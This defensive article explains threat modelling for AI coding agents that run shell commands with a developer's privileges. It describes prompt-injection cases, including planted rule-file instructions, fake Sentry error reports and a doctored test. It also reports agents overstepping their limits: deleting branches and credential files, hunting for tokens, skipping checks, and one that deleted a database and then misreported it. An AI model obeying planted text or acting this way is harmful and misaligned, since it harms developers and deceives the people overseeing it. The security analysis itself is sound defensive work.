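# Threat modelling for AI agents that run shell commands on a developer's machine

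## What these agents do and what a threat model is

An AI coding agent is a program that works on software by running a language model in a loop. The model takes in text and produces text that specifies an action. Ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next one. Many of these agents run on the developer's own computer and act mainly through the shell, a program that starts other programs in response to typed commands. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two examples. Such an agent can search a project, edit its files, run its tests and publish the result, all under the developer's account. It also reads a lot of text that the developer did not write. A threat model is a structured account of what could go wrong with such a system, who could cause it, and what to do about it.

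### The agent loop

Conventional software handles everything in the loop except the model's choices. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* calls this software the harness. It provides the model's tools and manages the context, which is the text the model receives at each step.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to add a diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces the project. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes almost exactly this case. The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a note of the current directory, and the developer's request. The model then outputs a request to use the shell tool, a harness function that runs a command string in a shell. The command is `cat README.md`, which prints the file.

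At this point nothing has run. The model can propose a call but cannot execute it, as Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam explain in *From model to agent* (2026). The harness checks the proposal against its permission rules at a step called the approval gate. In Claude Code's manual mode, the harness prompts the developer for approval before it runs a shell command. In auto mode, now the default for interactive terminal sessions, a classifier reviews most actions and blocks those it rates as risky. Once the command passes, the harness starts a shell, the shell starts `cat`, and `cat` prints the file. The harness appends that output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The loop stops when the model produces a message for the developer instead of another tool call.

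Each new prompt contains all of the previous one, so the README's text stays in the context for every later choice, at least until the harness condenses a long conversation into a summary. Bolin mentions that a single turn may involve hundreds of tool calls. A sentence the agent read near the beginning can therefore affect a command near the end, when the developer may have forgotten that the agent read the file.

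### What a command inherits

When the harness starts a shell, the operating system normally runs it as the user who launched the harness. The shell can then open any file the developer can, inside or outside the workspace (the project directory intended for the agent's work). It receives a copy of the environment variables, named settings that a program passes to the programs it starts, where developers often keep passwords and access tokens. It can read SSH keys, the files that let a developer log in to servers without a password. Command-line clients for code hosts and cloud services usually store a login, so the agent can use them without logging in again. The shell can also reach any network service the machine can, including internal ones.

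Anthropic writes, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." A sandbox, meaning limits that the operating system enforces on a command, can narrow the access an agent inherits from the developer. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) points out that without such limits, one shell command can reach the network, read secrets, rewrite a project's history or install packages. Developers need elevated privileges, and *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain* (Gumbley and Ryan) warns that a compromised assistant can move from the local machine to production systems.

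### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

Security researchers call this kind of permission ambient authority, which *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines as authority "that is exercised, but not selected, by its user". The paper compares it to doors without keys, which open for anyone entitled to pass. File access on Unix works this way. A program's request to open a file gives the file's name but no credential or purpose, and the operating system checks only whose account the program runs under. A command that prints the README and a command that prints a private key both succeed, because the developer's account may read both files.

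Programs with ambient authority are vulnerable to a failure that Hardy described in *The Confused Deputy* in 1988. Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers, had a compiler with permission to write to the system directory where it stored usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

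Hardy traced the loss to a compiler that held authority from both the user and the system and could not keep the two apart. Such a program is called a confused deputy when someone tricks it into using its authority on their behalf. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a single object that both names a file and carries permission to use it. A user with no right to the billing file would have had no capability for that file to pass to the compiler. The more obvious repairs would not have worked, because a check for the system directory would have blocked people with a legitimate reason to write there, and a check for the billing file would have missed other sensitive files.

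Coding agents closely resemble Hardy's compiler. Bouras and colleagues describe a harness that holds the user's privileges and a model that chooses the names of the things those privileges act on. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) identifies the two masters as the developer and whichever outside text the agent last retrieved. Unlike Hardy's user, who had a right to run the compiler, someone who writes a web page has no right to direct anyone's agent. That person supplies only words that name a file, a command or an address, and the authority comes from the developer's account.

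A remedy like Hardy's can still help. Bouras and colleagues built a harness that fixes the permissions for a task before the agent reads any file contents, using only the developer's request and the list of file names. It then gives each sub-agent a share of those permissions and refuses anything beyond them. In repair tasks with planted instructions, the attacker's intended effect occurred in 3 of 75 runs, compared with 33 to 47 of 75 under the alternatives, and the agents completed about as many repairs. The trial covered only five Python tasks, and Bouras and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can still misuse a permission its task requires.

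### Why the model confuses instructions with data

Agents are much easier to misdirect because current models cannot reliably separate the developer's request from everything else they read. David C explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, by comparing the problem with an older attack. In SQL injection, a visitor types database commands into a web form and a poorly written application runs them. Programmers can prevent this completely by sending the command and the visitor's data to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. A language model has no separate channel for data, because it receives everything as one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next one.

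In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing instructions in untrusted text, and the model follows them as if the developer had given them. Untrusted text is anything the agent reads that someone other than the developer could have written or changed. Willison coined the term, and his *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) distinguishes it from jailbreaking. In jailbreaking, an attacker directly tricks a model into producing output that embarrasses its maker, whereas the victim of prompt injection is typically the user.

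The prompt does contain some boundaries. Harnesses label each message with a role, such as user or tool, and companies train their models to give some roles priority over others. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) notes that the markers between messages are special symbols that ordinary text cannot produce. A simple rule based on those markers would identify the source of every message correctly, but models learn other cues instead, including wording and formatting that anybody can imitate. Across six models, requests that imitated the user succeeded between 63 and 104 per cent as often as the same requests from the real user. The test favoured the attacker because it allowed any characters in tool output, while some real tools would filter them. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) reports a compatible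 result, based on measuring how strongly a model's internal state represented injected text as the user's own. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2 per cent where that confusion was lowest to 70 per cent where it was highest.

The prompt's format marks the boundary, but the model does not reliably follow it. Better training could help, though how much is unclear. David C thinks the problem may never be fully solved. Edelman and colleagues found that training one model to resist imitations of a user's style did not protect it against imitations of the message format. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats labels, delimiters and warnings as useful engineering that creates no hard security boundary, and this seems the right assumption for a threat model. Training makes injection rarer, but the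 security argument should not depend on injection never succeeding.

### Three dangerous ingredients

A successful prompt injection makes a chatbot produce bad text, which the user can reject, but it makes a coding agent produce commands that run with the developer's privileges. Liu, Zhao and colleagues stress this danger in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026). They planted instructions in the coding-convention files that assistants load, and recorded success rates of 41 to 84 per cent on 2025 versions of Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Those rates are now out of date, but the hijacked assistants' actions are less dated: they searched for SSH keys and cloud credentials, created user accounts and changed login settings.

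Willison offers a quick test for the danger of data theft. An agent is exposed when it combines three things:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted text
- a way to send data out

When an agent has all three, a stranger can tell it in writing what to fetch and where to send it. Security specialists use the term exfiltration for sending private data to a place where an unauthorised party can read it. Removing any one of the three closes this route. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison found all three in a May 2025 attack that started from a public issue, a report that anyone can file on a project at the code-hosting service GitHub.

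Willison advises users to avoid combining private data, untrusted text and network access in one agent. This advice is hard to follow for an agent with an unrestricted shell, because the shell gives it access to private data and the network from the first command, and ordinary development work exposes it to untrusted text.

The test also doesn't cover sabotage. Bouras and colleagues describe a case in which a doctored software test prints an official-looking notice that a signing key has changed and asks the agent to put a new key in the source code. If the agent complies, the attacker can later forge logins to the finished product. No private data has left the machine, so removing the network connection would not have helped. Catching cases like this requires a method that starts from everything worth protecting.

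### Threat modelling and its vocabulary

Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, organises that method around four questions:

1. "What are we working on?" calls for a description or a simple diagram of the system.
2. "What can go wrong?" calls for a list of possible problems.
3. "What are we going to do about it?" calls for a decision on each problem.
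4. "Did we do a good job?" calls for a look back at the finished work.

Elsewhere Shostack defines threat modelling as "a collection of techniques for proactive security analysis of systems", and the questions are deliberately plainer. Their wording took shape between 2006 and 2014, and Shostack argues against paraphrasing it. "Working on" keeps attention on what is changing now, whereas "building" would invite an analysis of the entire system. For a coding agent, the scope is this agent on this machine with these settings. "What can go wrong?" avoids an argument about what counts as a threat. Asking what to do about a problem, rather than how to fix it, allows for accepting a risk, passing it to someone else or dropping the feature. David C, for example, suggests that a system unable to tolerate the remaining risk of injection may be a poor use for a language model. The last question covers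 whether the work was effective and worth the time.

Five terms recur in the answers.

| Term | Meaning | Example for a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | Something the threat model protects | An SSH key, private code, the integrity of a repository |
| Adversary | Someone who might cause harm, described by what they are able to do | A stranger who can file an issue but cannot log in to the developer's machine |
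| Entry point | A place where an adversary's input reaches the system | The text of an issue, the output of a test run |
| Trust boundary | A point where data or control passes between parties that deserve different degrees of trust | The step at which the harness adds a file's contents to the context |
| Trust assumption | A statement about a component that must be true for the security argument to hold | "The test command runs only code that the developer has reviewed" |

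Stellar's *How do we model threats?*, a guide for software developers, puts trust assumptions under "What are we working on?", alongside data flows. This makes sense because unwritten assumptions are hard to test later. Bouras and colleagues, for example, state that they trust the developer's request, the configured system prompt and the developer's private settings. They distrust everything that comes from the repository or from command output, and also the model's own tool calls, because the model has read text from both sources. They assume that an attacker can steer those calls but cannot alter the harness. They also state that their evaluation does not cover malicious file names, although their system reads file names when it sets permissions. Liu and colleagues list a 2025 vulnerability in Windsurf, another coding assistant, in which instructions in a file name reached the prompt. Because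 Bouras and colleagues state this limit, anyone who adopts their design can see that malicious file names need a separate check.

### When an agent calls a familiar tool

When a developer runs `git push` to send saved changes to a server, the server checks the credential and confirms that the account may write to the repository. Nothing checks whether the developer wants the push, because typing the command is taken as evidence that they do. When an agent runs the same command, the program, credential and checks are the same, but the agent may be running it because of a sentence that a stranger wrote in a file.

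*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes that static permissions treat an action the developer requested the same as one that malicious content triggered. It lists as an open problem how to make an agent's authority depend on where an instruction came from.

Gumbley and Ryan advise teams to include coding assistants explicitly in their threat modelling. An old threat model is most likely to mislead teams about familiar tools, because developers often trust a command on the unstated assumption that whoever runs it intends to. Printing a text file with `cat README.md` is about as safe as a command can be when a person runs it, but when an agent does, the file's text crosses a trust boundary into the context the agent uses to choose its next command.

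## Setting the scope and structure of the threat model

Shostack's four questions organise the work but don't specify what the written result should contain. For a coding agent, a usable threat model has nine parts: a description of the system, the assets, the adversaries and what they control, the entry points, the trust assumptions, the threats, the controls, the exclusions and the remaining risk. The order matters because each part draws on earlier ones. For example, judging a threat requires knowing which asset it affects.

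*CRV2 AppThreatModeling*, an older guide from the software security foundation OWASP, has a similar list that includes "trust levels", the access rights an application grants to each kind of outsider. These work poorly for coding agents, because a stranger with no access rights can still influence commands that run under the developer's account. The threat model therefore has to record what each adversary can write as well as what each may access.

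### What goes wrong when a part is missing

The threat model should describe how the agent actually runs. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* includes questions about how the system assembles its prompts, which outside data it takes in, which tools it can call and where a person must approve. The settings alone can be misleading. Li (2026) found in *ParseGap* that, in one version of Codex, a command matching an allow rule (a setting that lets certain commands run without asking) also ran outside the sandbox the user had chosen. A description copied from the settings would have listed the sandbox as a protection even though some commands ran outside it.

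Microsoft advises starting with assets instead of attacks, partly because this leads teams to ask what the system should never do. Without a list of assets, teams tend to focus only on the best-known attacks. A threat model built around credential theft can easily leave out sabotaged code or the loss of a file's only copy.

If a threat model omits the adversaries, nobody can tell whether a control is strong enough. A filter on issue comments may stop a stranger but do nothing about a contributor whose script the agent runs. If the threat model omits entry points, only the obvious ones get protection. Less obvious ones include error traces and package release notes, which OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* lists alongside issues and web pages.

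An unwritten trust assumption can fail without anyone noticing. Claude Code asks developers whether they trust a project when they first open it, and a developer might assume that the project can do nothing before they answer. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes two vulnerabilities, both now fixed, that broke this assumption. One let a project's code run before the developer accepted the trust prompt, and the other let a malicious project send out data, including Anthropic API keys. A developer who had written the assumption down would have known which earlier sessions to re-examine.

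A threat connects a cause to an asset. For example, text in a public issue could lead the agent to post private code in a comment. A threat model needs both threats and controls, because a control is hard to evaluate or remove if the threat it addresses isn't stated, and listing threats doesn't prevent them. Microsoft calls for an explicit response to every threat, with impact setting the threat's priority and likelihood shaping the response. It argues that multiplying a severe harm by a small probability makes the harm look negligible, even though a one-in-a-million event can happen thousands of times a day in a very large service. One developer works at a far smaller scale, but a long agent session still gives rare errors many chances to occur.

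If a threat model doesn't list its exclusions, readers may assume it covers those cases. The hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 shows the benefit of listing them. According to Rashidi, entrants had to attack Claude Code, Codex or Cursor during ordinary use, through something they controlled, such as a web page or a repository. Entrants demonstrated vulnerabilities in all three products. The rules excluded jailbreaks that crossed no security boundary and any attack that needed the agent's permission checks turned off. Developers who run an agent with those checks off can therefore see that the contest did not test their setup, which is presumably easier to attack.

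The final part of the threat model states what the controls will not stop. Microsoft considers some remaining risk an expected property of AI systems. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the auto mode classifier, one such control, let through 17 per cent of 52 dangerous actions collected from employees' real sessions. A threat model that omits this part implies that the controls always work and prevents anyone from deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

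### Finding threats by data flow, asset or tool

People who brainstorm threats tend to list attacks they already know. They can search more systematically by starting from how data moves, from the assets or from the tools.

A data-flow diagram shows programs and data stores, with arrows for data moving between them and lines for the trust boundaries the data crosses. STRIDE, a method developed at Microsoft, lists six kinds of threat to look for at each crossing. The definitions below follow Microsoft's.

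| Category | Meaning | Example with a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Using someone else's identity, for example with a stolen password | A planted comment imitates a message from the developer, and the agent obeys it |
| Tampering | Maliciously changing data | A stranger's proposed change adds a line to the agent's standing instructions, which then steers later sessions |
| Repudiation | Denying an action when nobody can prove otherwise | A contributor denies planting an instruction, and no log shows what the agent read |
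| Information disclosure | Exposing information to people who should not have it | The agent copies a private key into a public comment |
| Denial of service | Making a service unavailable to legitimate users | A misled agent floods a project with pointless issues |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining access beyond one's own rights | A stranger who can only file an issue causes a command to run under the developer's account |

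In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) applied STRIDE to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's machine. Their diagram had three main trust boundaries: where the user's input enters the agent, where the agent hands work to its tools, and where it contacts outside services. At each boundary, they asked what attacker-controlled data crosses, what privileged operation follows, and which component handles the transition. The last question is especially practical because answering it identifies the code to inspect.

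The researchers turned the answers into rules for scanning source code. The rules raised one scanner's detection rate from 21.7 to 66.8 per cent, and another's from 13.8 to 75.1 per cent, on 217 published vulnerability reports that had not been used to write them. Not all of the improvement can be credited to STRIDE, because the rules also drew on 229 earlier reports from the same project. They also produced many false alarms on current code.

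Zhang and colleagues left out repudiation because it concerns audit logs. They also left out most denial of service because scanning source code cannot reveal it. A developer has good reason to keep repudiation in the threat model, because the agent acts under the developer's name and, after an incident, only a log can show who chose an action and what the agent had read.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, considers STRIDE relatively easy to apply and a good starting point. STRIDE works best for finding places where outside data reaches a privileged operation, and less well when nobody exceeds their access rights. For example, an agent could destroy a week's work by deleting a folder that the developer's account is allowed to delete, without anyone stealing an identity or gaining a privilege.

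STRIDE's six threat categories do not fit AI agents neatly. *ASTRIDE* (2025) adds a category for threats specific to AI agents. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) applies the original six categories to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to external tools, and classifies "unpredictable behavior" as denial of service. That classification covers the disruption but not the possibility that an unpredictable agent will leak or corrupt data.

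Starting from assets avoids this difficulty. *Guide to Data-Centric System Threat Modeling* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2016), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, builds the analysis around selected data. For a coding agent, this means taking one asset at a time, such as the production credentials, and asking how any command could read, change or destroy it, whatever the reason. The method covers accidental deletion as well as theft. It can miss things that are valuable only because they give access to an asset, such as a build script or the agent's settings file. It also depends on the developer knowing where every copy of an asset is.

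Working through the tools means writing down what each program can read, change and contact, and what the developer believes about it. This is the best way to find where a tool's behaviour differs from its reputation, as with the inspection commands in Li's tests that could also write files. However, it can miss risks that arise when tools are combined. For example, one tool might read private files, another read public issues and a third post comments. Each looks acceptable alone, but together they supply all three of Willison's ingredients for data theft.

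For one developer's machine, it makes sense to list the assets first and then sketch a small data-flow diagram to find where untrusted text enters. STRIDE can be the checklist for each boundary, and reviewing each tool in turn can then test the assumptions. A large diagram of the whole system would take longer to draw and would soon be out of date.

### Dangerous actions without an attacker

All of these methods can miss the same threats if the list of adversaries contains only outsiders. Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action:

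- **Overeager behaviour:** the agent understands the user's goal but goes further than the user would approve, for example by using a credential it happened to find.
- **Honest mistakes:** the agent misjudges what an action will affect, for example by taking a shared resource for a test one.
- **Prompt injection:** planted instructions redirect the agent to an attacker's task.
- **A misaligned model:** the model pursues a goal of its own.

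Anthropic's internal incident log includes three cases that the company attributes to overeagerness. One agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted remote branches, another uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to change the structure of a production database.

Five examples of what auto mode should block come from the same log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and it tried to delete every remote branch that matched a pattern, though the user may have meant only local ones. Another agent hit a login error and began searching settings and environment variables for other tokens. An agent told to "cancel my job" picked the job with the most similar name, which could have been someone else's. One tried to share a script through GitHub's Gist service, although the script might have been confidential. When a deployment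 failed a preliminary check, another agent retried with an option that skipped the check.

Overeagerness and mistakes are hard to tell apart. Cancelling the wrong job looks like a mistake, but so does misinterpreting an instruction about branches, which Anthropic counts as overeager. The distinction can still help in choosing a control. Clearer names for shared resources might prevent an agent from cancelling the wrong job, but if an agent searches for tokens, the remedy is to leave fewer within its reach.

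Anthropic also wrote that it did not see misaligned models acting this way in practice. That statement dates from the Claude 4.6 models, several releases ago, so anyone who relies on it in a threat model should record its date and check it again for each new model.

A threat model limited to outside attackers misses overeager behaviour and honest mistakes. The modeller starts with someone hostile, identifies what that person can write, and traces that text to an asset. In the branch example, nobody hostile wrote anything, so the search has no starting point. Injection tests have the same limitation because they check whether the agent obeys planted hostile text, so they cannot detect an agent that does damage while carrying out an innocent request.

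*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether coding agents exceed their authority. In one scenario, a user casually asks for a tidy-up of a directory of five files. Two are clutter, two belong to the project, and the fifth, `.env.old`, holds the only copy of the production credentials. Three of the four products tested deleted `.env.old`. Across 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI exceeded their authority in 5.4 to 27.7 per cent of runs, depending on the product and model. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, did so in 0.2 to 4.5 per cent. *SNARE* (2026) reports a similar overall rate of 19.5 per cent across 20 combinations of agent and model.

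These results show that agents overreach even without an attacker, and that this behaviour varies with the harness even when the model is the same. The percentages do not estimate how often agents overreach in ordinary work, because the scenarios contain deliberate temptations and Qu and colleagues ran the agents without their permission checks. On matched scenarios, Claude Code never overreached when the prompt stated the authorised scope, but did so in 17.1 per cent of runs when it did not. A developer can therefore reduce the risk by stating limits in the prompt, though nothing enforces them.

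In 2025, a coding assistant from Replit deleted a production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*. The assistant then invented thousands of records and falsely reported that the deletion was irreversible. The article, which summarises an OWASP report, points out that an attacker could have exploited the same permissions through prompt injection.

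Including accidents therefore need not double the work. The developer can write each threat as an unwanted outcome, such as "a command deletes the production database", and list the possible causes beside it. A control that blocks the action covers all of them, as Anthropic also argues. The developer does need to estimate likelihood separately for each cause. A measured error rate helps predict future mistakes, but an attacker can keep trying until an attempt works, so a low attack success rate in a test is less reassuring. Research has been slow to connect accidents with attacks. Rashidi surveyed 39 papers on the security of agents' actions and found that none of those on access control dealt with harmless-looking actions outside the task's scope.

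### How published threat models differ

Four published threat models make different choices. GitHub's *Security Architecture* sets out the assumptions behind GitHub Agentic Workflows, which runs agents automatically on build servers (machines that compile and test software). *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) presents a shell that tracks where data came from and restricts where it can go. *ParseGap* (Li) compares what agents' permission checks approve with what the shell then does. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes running each command in a restorable container and judging its effects before keeping them.

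| Threat model | What the adversary controls | What is trusted | What is excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Agentic Workflows, GitHub | Any untrusted component, including the agent, within the privileges it has | The virtual machine, operating system kernel and container software; the firewall, model proxy and MCP gateway; the configuration and its compiler | Attacks on hardware or cryptography; side channels and covert channels |
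| FLOWSH, Kim and colleagues | Some of the data that tools return; the adversary can also see some effects, such as requests to their own server | The agent's configuration: system message, tool descriptions and language models | Direct observation of or tampering with traffic to and from the model |
| ParseGap, Li | Text the agent reads; files, links, Git metadata and scripts in the workspace | Inherited environment variables; configuration and system programs outside the workspace | Disclosure of files outside the workspace through an authorised command; denial of service |
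| Shall We Approve?, Wu and colleagues | Content in project files and tool output; the agent may also make mistakes or overreach unprompted | The approver, the rollback mechanism and the container boundary | No separate list, but the user's request is benign |

GitHub's *Under the hood* makes the most pessimistic assumption about the agent, which is that it will try to read and write things it shouldn't and misuse the channels it has. This assumption covers all four of Anthropic's causes, because the argument doesn't depend on why the agent acts. However, it requires a long list of other components to work. Wu and colleagues also count accidents and injection, but they trust the approver, which is a language model that reads tool output. Anthropic's classifier never receives tool output, because that output could contain hostile instructions.

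Something trusted in one threat model may be an attack route in another. Kim and colleagues trust tool descriptions, whereas OWASP warns that a malicious MCP server can hide instructions in them. Li trusts the environment variables a command inherits, but Help Net Security reports a 2026 vulnerability in Cursor that let attackers alter the environment in which approved commands ran. Neither assumption is unreasonable for an experiment, which has to hold some things fixed, but a developer who relies on the result still has to check that the assumption is true on their own machine.

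The exclusions limit what we can conclude from a good result. An agent could pass every one of Li's tests and still read a private SSH key, because reading files outside the workspace was out of scope. Another defence closes that gap only if its own threat model includes such reads. Rashidi found a more general omission. Every enforcement mechanism in the survey assumes an honest policy author, and none addresses errors in the policy itself. On a laptop, the policy author is usually a busy developer adding an allow rule to stop repeated prompts.

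### Why a laptop needs its own model

GitHub wrote its model for a build server, often a virtual machine that is deleted after one job. A laptop differs in the credentials it holds, how long changes last and who is watching.

Developers accumulate personal credentials on their laptops over years, many of them for unrelated projects. A build server should hold only the credentials its job needs, but these can be more powerful. OWASP notes that agents on build servers may have access to an organisation's secrets and deployment systems. According to GitHub, such secrets sit by default in environment variables and configuration files that every process on the virtual machine can see. The threat model for a build server therefore has to address the exposure of a few powerful secrets to everything in the job, and the one for a laptop has to address the agent's access to many credentials unrelated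 to its task.

Changes made to a laptop persist after the agent's session ends. A command can add a login key, schedule a program to run every night or edit the standing instructions that the agent loads in each session. Deleting a build server removes these changes, so an attacker who wants a lasting effect has to act through the server's outputs, such as a change to the repository or a published package. A threat model for a build server can reasonably concentrate on those outputs, but one for a laptop also has to cover the changes that remain on the machine and how the developer would find and remove them.

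Supervision also differs between a laptop and a build server. On a laptop, the developer usually starts the session and can answer questions, although someone who sees many approval prompts may stop reading them. A build server may start an agent automatically when a stranger proposes a change, and nobody may be watching. The same control can therefore behave differently in the two settings. For example, Claude Code's auto mode brings in the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in total, but if no user is available, the harness ends the process.

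Copying a threat model from one setting to the other can therefore make a sound assumption false. A model that relies on the developer to review unusual commands fails on an unattended server, where nobody is there to review them. Assumptions made for a server can also fail on a laptop. GitHub's permissive mode, meant for agents that need more access, lets the agent read and write the machine's home directory. On a fresh build server that directory may contain little besides the job's own files, but on a laptop it usually holds the developer's SSH keys, cloud logins and every other project.

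## Listing the text the agent reads and who can write it

Most entry points to a coding agent are text. A stranger who wants to steer the agent's choices has to get text into the model's context, so the developer needs a list of what reaches the context and who can write it. Tracing one real task from the first prompt to the last command produces a fuller list than one made from memory, which tends to include only issues and web pages.

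### Following one task

Suppose a developer asks an agent to find out why a shop's checkout page crashes for some customers. The agent reads an issue and its comments, fetches the crash from an error-tracking service, searches the source code, runs the tests, reads a library's documentation and looks up a message on the web. The developer can build the inventory from the session's transcript in five steps:

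1. Note what the harness adds to the context before the agent acts, such as standing instructions, tool descriptions and file names.
2. Go through the tool calls in order and note the text that each one returned.
3. Split any result that has several authors. A single command can print an issue's description by one person and comments by a dozen others.
4. Trace each piece back to everyone who could have written or changed it, and note who reviewed it before the agent read it.
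5. Compare what appeared on the developer's screen with what the model received.

For a public project, the result might look like this.

| Text | Who can write it | Who reviews it first | What the developer may not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue description | Anyone with an account | Usually nobody | Markdown comments that the formatted page leaves out |
| Issue comments | Anyone with an account | Usually nobody | Comments posted since the developer last looked |
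| Source files | Anyone whose change the project accepted; on an unmerged branch, whoever proposed it | A maintainer, for merged changes | Files the developer has never opened |
| READMEs | The same people as for source files | A maintainer, often less closely than for code | Markdown comments, as with issues |
| File names | Anyone who can add a file, including test data | Rarely anyone | The end of a long name in a file list |
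| Dependency documentation | The package's maintainers and contributors | The package's maintainers | Most of it, because the agent opens the installed copy |
| Build logs | The author of any program that runs during the build | Nobody | Lines that the harness folds away |
| Error reports | Anyone who can submit an error | Nobody | The full message behind a short summary |
| Web pages | The site's owner and anyone who can post there | Nobody on the developer's behalf | Text that a browser does not display |
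| Other command output | The author of the program and of any data it prints | Depends on the data | Lines that the harness folds away |

The column on authorship needs the most care, because the program that outputs a text often did not write it. `git log` is trustworthy, but it prints commit messages that contributors wrote. A build log mixes the compiler's messages with whatever the tests and installed packages print. When a text has passed through several programs, the developer should record the least trusted person who could have added to it.

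Dependency documentation is easy to overlook because the developer has already decided to install the package. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, imagines a package whose instructions tell the agent to run a malicious helper program before the tests. This looks like ordinary setup advice to the agent, and Willison is not sure how any version of auto mode could protect against it.

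A review covers only what the reviewer was looking for in the version they read. Someone who checks a README for accuracy may overlook a sentence meant for an AI agent. An issue's author can also edit it after a maintainer has read it, so a maintainer's review is weaker evidence for an issue than for a merged commit, which nobody can change without creating a new commit.

The agent can also read text that the developer doesn't see on screen. GitHub displays an issue as a formatted page, but an agent that fetches the issue receives the underlying Markdown, including any HTML comments the page hides. Liu and colleagues mention hidden Unicode characters as another way to disguise instructions. Some harnesses fold long command output into a few lines, so a developer can watch an entire session without seeing most of what the model read.

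An agent may read files that the developer's request doesn't mention. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, My Shell*, asked an agent to rewrite a README without mentioning a separate file of coding rules in which they had planted instructions. The agent found the rules file anyway, and the attack succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts. It therefore makes sense to repeat the listing for two or three different kinds of task, and to add rows whenever the developer connects a new service. For example, an agent that summarises a chat channel reads messages from everyone who can post there.

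### Strangers' text in a trusted service

A service's reputation doesn't tell you who wrote the text it delivers. Sentry, for example, is a widely used service that collects crash reports. A website that uses it typically includes a key in the code it sends to each visitor's browser, so that the browser can submit a report when something breaks. The key is public by design and lets the holder submit reports but not read them. Anyone who copies it can therefore report a crash that never happened.

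In June 2026 Tenet Security hijacked coding agents with an attack it named Agentjacking. Its report *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes how a single fake error report led agents to run an attacker's code on developers' machines. Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, explains that the attacker first found the target's public key and used it to submit the fake report to Sentry, without breaking into Sentry or stealing a password. When a developer later asked an agent to fix unresolved errors, the agent fetched the report through Sentry's MCP server. The planted text looked the same as Sentry's own repair advice, and the agent ran the attacker's code with the developer's privileges.

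Tenet Security found 2,388 organisations whose keys would accept such reports, and saw more than 100 agents act on them in controlled testing. Muncaster reports an 85 per cent success rate across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. The count of 2,388 does not show that all those organisations had connected an agent to Sentry, or that anyone had attacked them. Tenet also specialises in securing AI agents, so it benefits commercially from alarming figures. But the route exists regardless of those figures, because Sentry documents the key as safe to publish.

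Any visitor to a public website can write text into its Sentry reports, so the inventory has to record visitors as writers even though reading the reports requires a login. A developer who considered only the login might have marked Sentry as trusted. The same mistake is possible with a support desk, a shared inbox or a database of customers' orders, all of which may require a password and still contain text that strangers typed.

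Neither a content filter nor a prompt instruction closes the route. Sentry added a content filter after it received the report on 3 June, but SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* describes a broader fix as difficult, because agents treat untrusted output as commands. According to Muncaster, the agents ran the planted code even when instructed in the prompt to ignore untrusted data.

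### Grading text by author and endorsement

An inventory that lists "anyone" as the writer for half its sources still leaves open what the agent should be allowed to read. Integrity filtering, a feature of GitHub's Agentic Workflows, assigns text a level based on authorship and review, and removes text below a chosen level before the agent reads it. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* defines five levels.

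| Level | What qualifies |
|---|---|
| Merged | Merged pull requests (proposed changes that the project has accepted) and commits on the default branch |
| Approved | Content from the repository's owners, members and collaborators; everything in a private repository |
| Unapproved | Content from contributors, including first-time contributors |
| None | Content from anonymous users and first-time users with no history |
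| Blocked | Content from users whom the maintainers have explicitly blocked |

An item's starting level depends on its author's relationship to the repository. Maintainers can raise the item to "approved" by listing its author as trusted, adding a designated label or leaving a designated emoji reaction. A maintainer's disapproving reaction lowers the level, even if another maintainer has endorsed the item, and a block overrides everything else. For example, a newcomer's comment could start at "none", rise to "approved" when one maintainer adds a thumbs-up, and fall back to "none" when another adds a thumbs-down.

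The right threshold depends on the task. GitHub Next suggests `merged` for agents that review or restructure code, `approved` for agents that update documentation, and `unapproved` for agents that sort incoming issues. Agents that sort issues have to read text written by strangers, so the filter protects them least.

The filter is built on decentralised information flow control, a well-studied security model in which every agent and every piece of data carries two sets of tags. Integrity tags record how trustworthy something is, and secrecy tags record where it came from. Two rules govern what an agent may do:

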